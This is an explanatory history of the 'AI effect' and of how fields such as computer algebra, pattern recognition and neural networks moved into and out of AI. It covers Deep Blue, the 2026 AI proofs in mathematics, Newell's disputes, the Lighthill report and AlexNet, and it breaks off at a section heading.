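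Both versions have odd results. If the field succeeded completely and machines surpassed people at everything, AI would have no subject left. A task that was always beyond people, such as reading a billion documents in an afternoon, never enters H, however much intelligence a machine might need to do it. *On the Definition of Intelligence* objects that such a definition is centred on humans and depends on the date.

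These faults are serious in a definition of intelligent machines, but they matter less in Rich's definition, which describes a field. Researchers naturally move on from solved problems. It is a mistake to infer from this that a chess program stopped being AI when it won, because the program itself has not changed.

### Computer algebra

The model fits computer algebra well. Early AI researchers wanted programs that could work on formulas as well as numbers, for instance by factoring x² − 5x + 6 into (x − 2)(x − 3), or by differentiating and integrating. Integration looked like a good test of intelligence because students find it hard. They have to guess which of the tricks they have learned will help.

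According to O'Toole, researchers then made such progress that the whole subject was no longer considered part of AI and became a subfield of algorithm design and analysis. Wounded human pride seems an unlikely explanation for this change. Reliable procedures had replaced guesswork, and people who study procedures are the best qualified to improve them. The products were named for the job they do, as route planners and spam filters are, so an engineer who buys a computer algebra system has no particular reason to think of it as AI.

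Something similar happened to theorem proving, where the field began. Haigh's earlier column in Communications of the ACM cites the historian Stephanie Dick, who showed that later theorem provers were far more capable than the Logic Theorist. They also worked differently, and their designers did not claim to imitate human thought or brand them as AI. Work on theorem proving continued without the hope that such programs would show how people reason.

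To show that the AI effect occurred, one has to show that people called a useful system AI and then stopped. George Dantzig's linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under many constraints, is not an example. It is useful for optimising systems too complex to search in full, which was much of the purpose of early AI programs, but nobody had ever called it AI.

### When the trick is explained

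Alan Turing noticed another cause before the field had a name. In the final section of a 1948 report, "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", he wrote that a machine whose behaviour we can predict and explain gives us "little temptation to imagine intelligence". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) links this remark to the design of Turing's later test, in which the questioners were to be average people, not experts on machines, because experts might explain away whatever the machine did.

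The same paper treats the AI effect as the counterpart of the *ELIZA effect*, people's readiness to see a mind in a very simple program. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, picked keywords out of what users typed and put them into questions a psychotherapist might ask. Weizenbaum was shocked by how seriously users took it. People may overestimate a program when they don't know how it works and underestimate it once they do.

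The mathematician Terence Tao has described the same disappointment with current systems, comparing it to learning how a magician did a trick. He doubts that today's tools can achieve true general intelligence and proposes calling their ability "artificial general cleverness", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*. He means the ability to solve complex problems with partly improvised methods, which may involve chance, raw computing power or material from the training data.

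An explanation of how a machine works isn't enough to show that it lacks intelligence. If human thought also has physical causes, a complete account of a person's brain would dispel the impression of intelligence just as thoroughly, but we wouldn't conclude that the person had been stupid all along. The evidence has to come from the details of the explanation. ELIZA, for example, made no use of what a sentence meant, so we can predict that it will fail whenever a good reply depends on the meaning. The objection that it was only following a program doesn't identify any such weakness, because it applies to every program.

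### Deep Blue

Deep Blue is the standard example of the AI effect, but its story is more complicated than people usually suggest. Human players cannot look at every move, so they concentrate on the promising ones. Early chess programs tried to do the same by pruning a tree of possible moves, much as the Logic Theorist pruned its tree of inferences. According to Sweeney, these programs became extremely complicated and played only moderately well, and programmers replaced them with simpler designs that relied on faster hardware with more storage.

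Deep Blue ran on 32 linked computers, each with six chips designed for chess. It could evaluate 100 million positions a second, according to a source that Sweeney cites from the year before the match. It had a store of past games but did no learning.

IBM's statement that Deep Blue was not AI makes sense if AI means a machine that thinks as people do, but hardly any AI research fits that definition. Sweeney sorted the 996 works of AI research cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook and found that only 27 modelled human thinking or behaviour, while 987 aimed at correct or ideal results by whatever means. Sweeney put game-playing programs in the second group. Anyone who excludes Deep Blue for not playing like a person would also have to exclude nearly all of this research.

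McCarthy was disappointed too, for a different reason. He had wanted researchers to learn something about intelligence from chess, but he saw Deep Blue as a brute-force machine with no deep understanding of the game. He disliked the AI effect but did not consider Deep Blue a good example of it.

A system can lose the AI label because it shows that its task takes less intelligence than people thought. Before 1997, many people reasoned roughly that playing chess at the highest level takes general intelligence, so a machine that played at that level would have it. Deep Blue played at that level but could do nothing else, and the sensible conclusion was that chess doesn't take general intelligence. Haigh describes the result ironically, writing that instead of declaring computers superior to us, "we have collectively agreed that intelligence is not needed to play chess". But this agreement was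 at least partly a discovery. Until then, people had only seen great chess played by humans, who have general intelligence, so they couldn't tell how much of it the game requires.

Deep Blue's main method was search, which AI researchers had used since the Logic Theorist, so the discovery about chess doesn't imply that Deep Blue was not AI.

### Protecting what seems human

The remaining explanation, a psychological one, is that people may revise their standards because they want to remain special. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, tested this idea after noticing that discussions of AlphaGo's victories often turned to what AI could not yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their method.

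One study listed 20 human attributes. People share ten of them with AI, including computation, language, logic and face recognition. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as humour, morality, love and relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division: they rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but by a small margin on the shared attributes and a large one on the rest.

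In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read one about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than the others did. In a further experiment, the researchers merely told people that AI was improving, and got the same result. The two psychologists wrote, in an account published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that they ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, all in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous.

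Santoro and Monin named their finding "the AI Effect", but it differs from the older AI effect. They asked what is essential to being human, not whether any machine was intelligent or deserved to be called AI. They had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes that machines share, but people did not, and instead gave more importance to other attributes. People who had just read about AI considered logic as central to human nature as anyone else did. That counts against the simplest psychological explanation, in which people stop considering an ability important when a machine acquires it.

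Contact with a chatbot may have the opposite effect. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the psychologist pilyoung describes a study in which people exposed to ChatGPT came to question whether the human mind is unique in what it can do and in its capacity to feel.

Research on art gives more direct evidence that people change their standards in response to AI. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after the release of ChatGPT, participants in Reddit art forums and critics writing for Artnet gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI. Much else changed in the art world over those months, so the researchers also ran a preregistered experiment. Criteria that AI is less able to meet mattered more to participants who judged an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one than to participants who had seen only human work.

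### Bias or correction?

Someone may reject a test of intelligence after a machine passes it because they would never accept any machine as intelligent and will always find a new demand. Or they may have sincerely believed that only an intelligent being could pass, then learned they were wrong by looking at how the machine did it. Onlookers can find it hard to tell these cases apart, but the difference matters because someone who always finds a new demand will also explain away successes that ought to worry them.

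The date of an objection can show whether someone changed the standard after a machine met it. In *Grant Sanderson*, a July 2026 interview, Patel recalled asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, three years earlier whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, wouldn't simply be artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term means a machine able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Sanderson had replied that winning gold would turn out to be one more benchmark. AI systems have since reached that level without being able to do everything a person can, and Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right. Sanderson had doubted the test before any machine passed it, so he was not changing his standard in response to a machine's success.

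It also helps to ask whether critics judge people the same way. Monin observed that critics dismissed each new advance as mere mimicry and pattern matching, although people also learn by imitation and rely on many faulty shortcuts. A critic who says a machine doesn't understand because it imitates should either say the same of a child or explain the difference.

A critic who has learned something can usually say what is missing in a way that somebody could check, such as "Deep Blue would be helpless if we changed the rules of chess." "It isn't real intelligence" can't be checked unless the critic says more. If a later machine copes with changed rules, the critic who made the specific claim has to give it credit or have a very good reason not to.

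Researchers can isolate bias by changing only the label. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports that people liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when they thought AI had made it. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Some of this may not be prejudice, since people may reasonably care who made a work of art. But that doesn't justify rating the same picture as less creative, and it certainly doesn't justify judging a proof less correct or a translation less accurate.

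A skill can come to count for less as a sign of intelligence because it has become common, rather than because of bias or the correction of a mistake. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) cites the psychologist Robert Sternberg on arithmetic, which was prominent in earlier intelligence tests such as Thurstone's Primary Mental Abilities of 1938 but was later downgraded, partly because of calculating machines. The paper argues that we use "intelligent" as praise for what is rare, and quick, accurate calculation is not rare once everyone has a calculator. Arithmetic became less useful for telling people apart, without anyone discovering that it had been easy all along or needing to feel threatened.

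By these standards, the case of Deep Blue is mixed. Simon had named the chess championship as a goal forty years in advance, so AI researchers could hardly complain that it was the wrong goal once a machine had reached it. But the critics corrected a mistake about chess, because they could say exactly what the machine lacked and were right about it. IBM also refused to call Deep Blue AI, but its refusal didn't correct any mistake.

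### Chatbots have kept the name

Language models are an exception to the AI effect. They work, and hundreds of millions of people use them, yet the AI label has stuck more firmly than ever. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who once dismissed chatbots built like ELIZA: "Chatbots of this kind are not AI." Haigh adds that internet chatbots now define AI for users and investors. O'Toole also suspects that the old attitude may be obsolete.

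The causes of the AI effect help explain why large language models are still called AI. A route planner is named after its one job, but a system that translates, programs and drafts letters has no single job to be named after, and the name of the technique, "large language model", is awkward to say. Language models also remain mysterious, because nobody can read through a model's weights and see why it gave a particular answer, whereas a programmer can follow Deep Blue's search step by step. Finally, the name "AI" now helps sell products, though many people avoided it in the 1990s.

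Rich's definition does worst here because it implies that translation should have stopped counting as AI once programs translated better than most people, and hardly anyone says it did.

People now withhold praise rather than the AI label. They seldom deny that a chatbot is AI, but they do deny that it is *really* intelligent, or that it has produced a real poem, a real solution or real mathematics. Tao, for example, speaks of artificial "general cleverness" rather than intelligence.

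### The proofs of 2026

The best recent case comes from mathematics. When the Clay Mathematics Institute announced million-dollar prizes for each of seven famous problems in 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes said that these problems "are totally inaccessible to computers". An OpenAI model refuted this in September 2026 by solving one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* quotes Connes's remark alongside news of the result.

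On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

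Many mathematicians gave AI credit for the proof. Jonathan Keating of Oxford called it a "very big leap forward" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist, admits in Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does. He takes comfort from chess, which people still enjoy although computers play it better.

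Others denied that the machine had done mathematics. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compared the proof to a helicopter that flies to the top of Everest, a great achievement in helicopter technology that has "nothing to do with mountaineering". The comparison works only if the point of mathematics is to work out the proof and not just to have the result. Many mathematicians do feel that way about their work, but an engineer who needs the theorem won't mind that a machine proved it.

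*After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), argued the point in more detail after the Navier–Stokes result. They distinguish a *logical* proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. They hold that a real solution must be both. For most of history the two went together, since nobody could have produced a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible, and what it gave for Navier–Stokes may so far be only an answer rather than a real solution.

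The dates mostly favour the critics against the charge that they changed their standard after the fact. The American mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they have no quota of theorems to fill. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), an essay from April, months before the autumn's proofs, opens with a similar remark by Thurston. De Toffoli and Duede also apply their standard to people. They recall the complaint that Thurston's own proofs of one major theorem were so incomplete that they blocked progress in the area, and they agree that an inspiring argument with gaps is not a full solution either.

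They concede that future AI systems will probably produce proofs that are both certified and intelligible. Most critics of AI have not been willing to say this much in advance. But they add that mathematics would not be "solved" even then, because mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions, teach and sustain a community. That may be true, but it also means that no proof could change their conclusion. A second article by De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, suggests that the flood of machine-checked results might lead mathematicians to articulate a new ideal of proof. A new ideal may be a good idea, but anyone who adopts it in response to AI's success should say so.

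Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes judging a paper's human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. This is the same subtraction as H minus C(t), so what counts as human merit will shrink as the tools improve. Guo applies the rule to credit for people, though, and draws no conclusion about whether the tools are intelligent.

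Tao's reaction is easier to test. In March 2026, eight months before the proof, he said that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or a new connection found between distant areas. After the proof, he said in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from what Alpöge and Claude did, and compared it to strip-mining.

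The two remarks are consistent, but they leave open whether the proof contains new mathematics, which mathematicians can find out by studying it. Keating found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but at first glance the full proof looked completely different to him. If its 17 million lines do contain new mathematics, then by the standard Tao set in March, the machine did what made the problem worth solving. If they only combine known techniques, mathematicians will have learned that proving the Riemann hypothesis, like playing chess well, required less than they thought.

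## Which fields parted from AI, and how did neural networks return?

In 1971, when the second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence met in London, its organisers decided to stop accepting papers that dealt purely with pattern recognition, the sorting of inputs such as images or sounds into classes. Researchers in the two fields had come to use different mathematics, work in different departments and admire different results. The AI effect can't explain the decision, because machines were still poor at recognising things and nobody was dismissing a solved problem.

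### Newell's list of disputes

Allen Newell, who had helped to design the Logic Theorist, tried to explain such separations. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, drew up a table of 36 disputes, some of them repeats, with rough dates and the effect of each. He warned readers that he was "not just a participant but a partisan". He also admitted that a dispute doesn't literally cause a split, and is at best a visible sign of what many scientists believe. These entries concern AI's borders with its neighbours:

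| Dispute | Dates | Effect, according to Newell |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic or continuous systems | From 1955 | Split AI from cybernetics |
| Psychology or the physiology of nerves | 1955–1965 | Split AI from cybernetics |
| Problem-solving or recognition | 1955–1965 | Split AI from pattern recognition |
| Performing tasks or learning | 1955–1965 | Split AI from pattern recognition |
| Heuristics or algorithms | 1955–1965 | Isolated AI within computer science |
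| Competence or performance in language | From 1965 | Split linguistics from AI and psychology |
| Syntax or semantics | 1965–1975 | Split linguistics from AI |
| Problem-solving or recognition, again | 1965–1975 | Brought recognition back into AI through robotics |

The dispute over symbolic and continuous systems was about how to describe an intelligent machine. Cyberneticians and engineers wrote equations for quantities that change smoothly, as physicists do. Newell's side described the machine in terms of its program, including its symbols and data structures. Theories of these two kinds are almost impossible to compare, and Newell thought the choice even affects which problems a scientist considers important. The people who worked with continuous quantities ended up in electrical engineering departments, and the AI researchers in computer science departments.

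In the early 1960s, researchers in these fields still went to the same conferences and held almost every combination of views. By about 1965 they had divided into two groups. AI researchers wrote symbolic programs to solve problems and drew ideas from psychology, while pattern recognition researchers built networks that learned to recognise things and drew on the physiology of nerves. Newell conceded that by almost any account "pattern recognition and AI should be a single field".

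Newell was less even-handed about what each side thought of the other's work. AI researchers saw recognition as trivial compared with proving theorems or playing games. Their rivals believed that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate, and that abilities people share with other animals, such as seeing, were the hard part. Newell called this belief a myth, but later results fit it fairly well. A machine beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any program could reliably identify what was in a photograph.

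Funding mattered as well as intellectual disputes. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks, reports that MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what the US Air Force and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, spent on AI research between 1964 and 1974. The same small group of researchers also had access to the large computers their programs needed. Researchers who preferred another approach therefore had little to gain by calling it AI.

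AI researchers soon returned to recognition. In 1965 Lawrence Roberts published work on a program that recognised solid shapes with flat faces. It had to break a scene into parts and describe them in a structure of symbols, rather than name a single object. Before long, laboratories at MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute were building robots that combined vision with movement. Electrical engineers continued to work on pattern recognition in their own departments, and for years their work on computer vision was not considered AI. Newell remembered little controversy between the two groups and no real attempt to come together.

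### The break with linguistics

Linguistics had never been part of AI, so the two fields lost contact rather than split. It was already an established discipline when Noam Chomsky began to transform it in the late 1950s. Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's general knowledge of a language, from performance, the production of sentences, which stress or a poor memory can affect. Linguists gave competence absolute priority, and Newell thought it would be hard to find a more effective way to separate fields. AI programs had to perform, so by this standard no finding in AI could matter much to linguists, although AI researchers could still use ideas from linguistics.

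They also disagreed about whether people work out a sentence's syntax (its grammar) separately from its semantics (its meaning). Chomsky's theory put the two in separate modules. AI researchers came to think that a listener has to use both at once. A pair of sentences credited to Anthony Oettinger, which Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, shows why: "Time flies like an arrow. Fruit flies like a banana." To find the verb in each sentence, a listener has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

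AI researchers built programs that used knowledge of the world to understand language, and started a conference series for this work. Newell could identify only one mainstream linguist among the contributors to the first meeting. Machine translation, which people in the early 1950s saw as part of the work on intelligent machines, had already developed into a separate field, computational linguistics.

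### Two ways to find a route

Newell thought the dispute over heuristics and algorithms might have been the most important of AI's first decade. People then used "algorithm" to mean a procedure that guarantees a solution, whereas a heuristic program relies on rules of thumb that may fail. Most programmers found it odd, or even frivolous, to give a computer half-baked rules when a person could analyse the problem properly first.

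The logician Hao Wang showed the strength of this view in 1960 with a theorem prover that used results from mathematical logic and performed much better than the Logic Theorist. AI researchers replied that they wanted to find out how people would solve such problems. The leaders of MACSYMA, a computer algebra project at MIT, agreed with Wang's approach and described their work as "not part of AI", although it had grown out of two earlier AI programs. So computer algebra left AI partly because some of its leaders chose to, and not only because its methods improved.

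Edsger Dijkstra's route-finding algorithm and A\*, which the builders of the robot Shakey devised, show how thin the line can be. Suppose you want the shortest way from your home to the station, and the map has these roads:

- home to the bridge, 4 km, and the bridge to the station, 5 km
- home to the hill, 5 km, and the hill to the station, 5 km
- home to the mill, 3 km, and the mill to the lake, 3 km, both in the wrong direction

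Both algorithms keep a list of places they know how to reach. They repeatedly pick the most promising place on the list, look at the roads that leave it, and add the places at the other end. They stop when they pick the station. They differ only in how they decide which place is most promising. A\* picks the place *n* with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g(n)* is the length of the shortest route found so far from home to *n*, and *h(n)* is an estimate of the distance still to go, here the straight-line distance to the station. Dijkstra's algorithm picks the place with the lowest *g(n)* and makes no estimate.

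| Place | Distance from home, *g* | Straight line to the station, *h* | Total, *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Bridge | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Hill | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lake | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Station | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Dijkstra's algorithm goes down the first column of numbers, picking the mill, the bridge, the hill, the lake and finally the station. A\* picks the bridge first because its total of 8 is the lowest. From there it finds the station, whose total of 9 is lower than the hill's 10 or the mill's 14, so it picks the station and stops. Both return the 9 km route over the bridge, but A\* does so without exploring routes beyond the mill or the hill.

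If *h* is zero everywhere, A\* is Dijkstra's algorithm. As long as *h* never overestimates the remaining distance, A\* guarantees the shortest route, so it counts as an algorithm even in the strict sense of the time. One can still argue that the estimate alone makes A\* AI and leaves Dijkstra's algorithm as ordinary computing, because the estimate is knowledge about the problem, and AI researchers regarded search guided by such knowledge as their central technique.

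Newell himself found it hard to define the distinction technically, because whether a procedure is heuristic depends on the problem and on what its user knows. Haigh's explanation in Communications of the ACM, based on who the inventors were and what they were working on, fits this pair better than any difference between the methods does.

### Lighthill's plan to divide the field

Newell described separations that had already happened. In Britain the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill proposed a new one. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* for the Science Research Council, which funded university science, after two months of reading and talking to researchers. The council published it in 1973. Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

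- A, advanced automation, which aims to replace people for specific purposes, such as reading printed characters, translating, or finding the shortest path through a network
- B, building robots, which imitate human abilities such as coordinating hand and eye without doing any useful job, and which is meant to form a bridge between the other two
- C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, which builds models of how brains work and compares them with experiments

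Lighthill thought that category A, automation, and category C, the study of the nervous system, had clear aims and some respectable results. But he thought automation had more in common with control engineering and general computer science, and the study of the nervous system with psychology and neurobiology, than the two had with each other. If AI consisted only of these two categories, he saw good reason to give them separate funding and departments. The case for a single field depended on robots to link the two, and he judged that they were failing to do so. He predicted that AI would undergo something close to a split over the next 25 years.

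Haigh writes in *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important centre for AI in Britain. Edinburgh was known for building robots, so the question about category B may never have been fully open, though this doesn't refute Lighthill's argument.

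In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy objected that the scheme had no place for AI's main scientific activity, which he described as the study of information and problem-solving independently of applications and of how animals or people solve problems. Chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors", so someone can study looking ahead without studying either. This is a good answer to the charge that AI has no subject of its own, but it doesn't show that AI researchers were studying the subject well, and McCarthy admitted that many were not. He wrote that much of the field suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works.

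Lighthill's forecast was about half right. Two general conferences had once dominated AI, but by the early 2010s, Haigh writes, researchers had spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots and computer vision. Still, the field did not break up, and at first it grew quickly. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society for computing professionals, grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978.

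In 1972, Lighthill also noticed that programs succeeded to the extent that people built in detailed knowledge of each problem, and he reasonably expected the specialities to separate as a result. But forty years later, researchers in one speciality after another were replacing this hand-built knowledge with the same kind of neural network.

### Dropping the name

Companies that had adopted AI in the 1980s dropped the word more readily than universities did. XCON, one of the best-known expert systems, turned customers' orders for DEC computers into working configurations. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. Haigh tells this story in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM.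 He also quotes Drew McDermott, a Yale professor who in 1984, during the boom, imagined a backlash in which "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else".

During the 1990s, according to Haigh, the industry rebranded the basic idea of an expert system as business logic. The same idea was central to the new field of network security. Expert systems lost the AI name after their market had collapsed, which doesn't fit the old joke that useful systems stop being called AI because they work. What remained was useful enough to sell, but the AI label had come to put buyers off.

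Speech recognition shows that two organisations could label the same task differently at the same time. ARPA classified its speech programme of the 1970s as AI. Hearsay-II, one of the best-known systems of the period, combined separate sources of knowledge about sounds, words, grammar and meaning. IBM also worked on speech recognition, hoping it would create a new market for its large computers. Fred Jelinek's group there wrote no rules about language, and he joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The group instead trained a statistical model to predict which word was likely to follow another, using whatever text it could find. The largest source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case.

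By 1984 the IBM system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though it needed a mainframe and a whole night for each sentence. People at IBM did not think of this as AI, which in those years mostly meant symbols and rules. But IBM later presented Watson as an example of AI, even though it also used statistics, winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by finding phrases statistically similar to the question. The difference in labels therefore can't be explained by method. In *The History of AI*, a set of workshop slides, Haigh concludes that the label depends more on who funds a technology and where people develop it than on its technical content. IBM's record supports him, but it shows that timing matters too. The company denied in 1997 that Deep Blue used AI, when the label was less desirable than it had become by 2011.

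### How neural networks left AI

Neural networks were on the Dartmouth list of topics, and Minsky had built one as a student in 1951. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron made them famous. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to become the first non-living thing able to recognise its surroundings without human training. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks cannot do.

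The standard example is a function called "exclusive or", which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A simple perceptron multiplies the first input by a weight *w*₁ and the second by a weight *w*₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. To compute "exclusive or", it would have to meet four conditions:

- with both inputs at 0, the sum is 0 and must not exceed the threshold, so *t* ≥ 0
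- with only the first input at 1, *w*₁ > *t*
- with only the second input at 1, *w*₂ > *t*
- with both inputs at 1, *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

The two middle conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*. Because *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore, no weights satisfy all the conditions, and no amount of training can find them.

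An extra layer of units, called a hidden layer, solves the problem. One hidden unit can respond when at least one input is 1 and another only when both are, and the output unit then responds when the first is active and the second is not. But researchers at the time had no established way to train a hidden layer, because an error in the output might come from any of several paths through the network. Minsky and Papert were also sceptical about networks with more layers.

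Cardon and colleagues describe *Perceptrons* as an excommunication. They report that researchers abandoned neural networks and funders stopped supporting them after Rosenblatt's early death in 1971, but that the book's effects probably went further than Minsky and Papert intended. The book's role seems to have been smaller than this account implies, since Newell dates AI's separation from pattern recognition to 1965, four years before the book appeared. It probably gave AI researchers a respectable reason to ignore work that most of them had already stopped following.

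AI textbooks completed the exclusion of neural networks from the field. Haigh found seven from 1971 to 1977, whose eight authors all held degrees from MIT or Stanford. Patrick Winston's, the most widely adopted, never mentioned neural networks, even though he specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave them two sentences. Rich wrote of the many attempts to build learning programs from a random network that "none of them have met with any degree of success".

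Students who learned AI from these books could not know what was missing. In 1994 Haigh, then a student at Manchester, interviewed the professor who led the university's AI group, who told him that AI had perhaps three islands of success and that neural networks were the most recent. Haigh was startled when he reread this thirty years later, because he had since learned that neural networks were as old as the field.

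### Rebuilding under other names

Research on neural networks continued in psychology, physics and electrical engineering, usually as pattern recognition or machine learning. A group of biologists, physicists and computer scientists formed out of a meeting that Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised in La Jolla, California, in 1979. The group published two volumes in 1986 as *Parallel Distributed Processing*. It avoided the name AI, and according to Cardon and colleagues, it chose "parallel distributed processing" because "connectionism", the name of its own approach, had a bad reputation.

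In the same year David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a way to train hidden layers. Earlier versions existed, including one by Seppo Linnainmaa from 1970 and one by Paul Werbos from 1974. It works as follows:

1. Run an example through the network and measure the error in the output.
2. Work backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error.
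3. Adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat with more examples.

Yann LeCun used the method at Bell Laboratories to read handwritten postcodes, working with 9,298 digits from American mail. By 1996 commercial machines were using the laboratory's technology to read cheques.

Neural networks then went out of fashion a second time, this time among machine learning specialists. A rival method, the support vector machine, appeared in 1992 and did very well on small sets of data. Its training problem is also convex, meaning the error is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so the method is certain to find the best solution. A neural network's error has many valleys, and training, which moves downhill, may stop in one that is far from the lowest.

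Reviewers raised this objection repeatedly. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that until 2010 nobody could publish a paper about neural networks, and that when LeCun visited his laboratory, people tried to avoid having lunch with him. In 2007 the main machine-learning conference, NIPS, rejected papers by the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The group organised its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and drove people there from the conference. LeCun argued that if experiments keep showing that a method works and the theory cannot guarantee it, then the theory is at fault.

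Machine-learning specialists had little interest in rejoining AI. Their conference, NIPS, had started in 1987 and by the 2010s was much larger than the main American AI conference. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists to help select its papers, but few were willing.

### AlexNet

The turning point came in October 2012, at a computer vision conference that discussed the results of the ImageNet contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had worked on AlexNet, a network with many layers that ran on graphics processors. Six years later, the researcher who had avoided lunch with LeCun gave the error rates from memory as 17% for AlexNet and about 27% for each of the best three other entries. Nobody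 disputes that the margin was large.

AlexNet learned from the photographs which edges, corners and textures to look for, whereas other teams had spent years choosing such features by hand. When an audience member asked LeCun whether these networks differed from those he had invented in the 1980s, he replied that "they're exactly the same and we won all the competitions with them".

He was exaggerating, since researchers had improved the networks in many ways. But much of the change was in data and hardware. ImageNet eventually held 14 million images, about 1,500 times as many as LeCun's collection of digits. Graphics processors could train a network up to 70 times faster than before. A reviewer in 2005 who thought neural networks performed no better than the alternatives may well have been right, given the data and machines available then.

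### What the citations show

Cardon and colleagues also traced the rivalry in the scientific literature by searching Web of Science, a large index of research publications, in February 2018. They found 65,522 symbolic papers, which used terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" or "Prolog" (a programming language for logic), and 106,278 connectionist papers, which used terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" or "backprop". They then compared how many works each group cited from each period between 1935 and 2005, adjusting for the total number of publications in the index.

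Connectionist work led in the early years, when cybernetics was at its height. Symbolic work overtook it during the 1960s and stayed ahead until the early 1990s. From the mid-1990s, connectionist work was clearly dominant again.

This last result is surprising because the mid-1990s are also when neural network researchers began to have trouble getting published. The likely explanation is that the chart places cited works in the years they were published. It begins in 1935, before the terms "perceptron" and "expert system" existed, so the early works must be included because later papers cite them. If so, an article that almost everyone ignored in 1998 can score highly because thousands of people cited it after 2012. The chart would then be a much better record of which old work later proved important than of what researchers thought of it at the time.

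It also doesn't track the AI label, since neither search included the words "artificial intelligence". To track the label, Cardon and colleagues used a third set, the 27,656 publications that mention the term. They took the 100 authors these papers cite most and linked those who often appear in the same reference lists. Using a program to look for clusters, they found two, one with McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, and the other with Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton. So by 2018 both traditions belonged to the literature on AI, but papers that cited one tended not to cite the other.

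### Why the AI name came back

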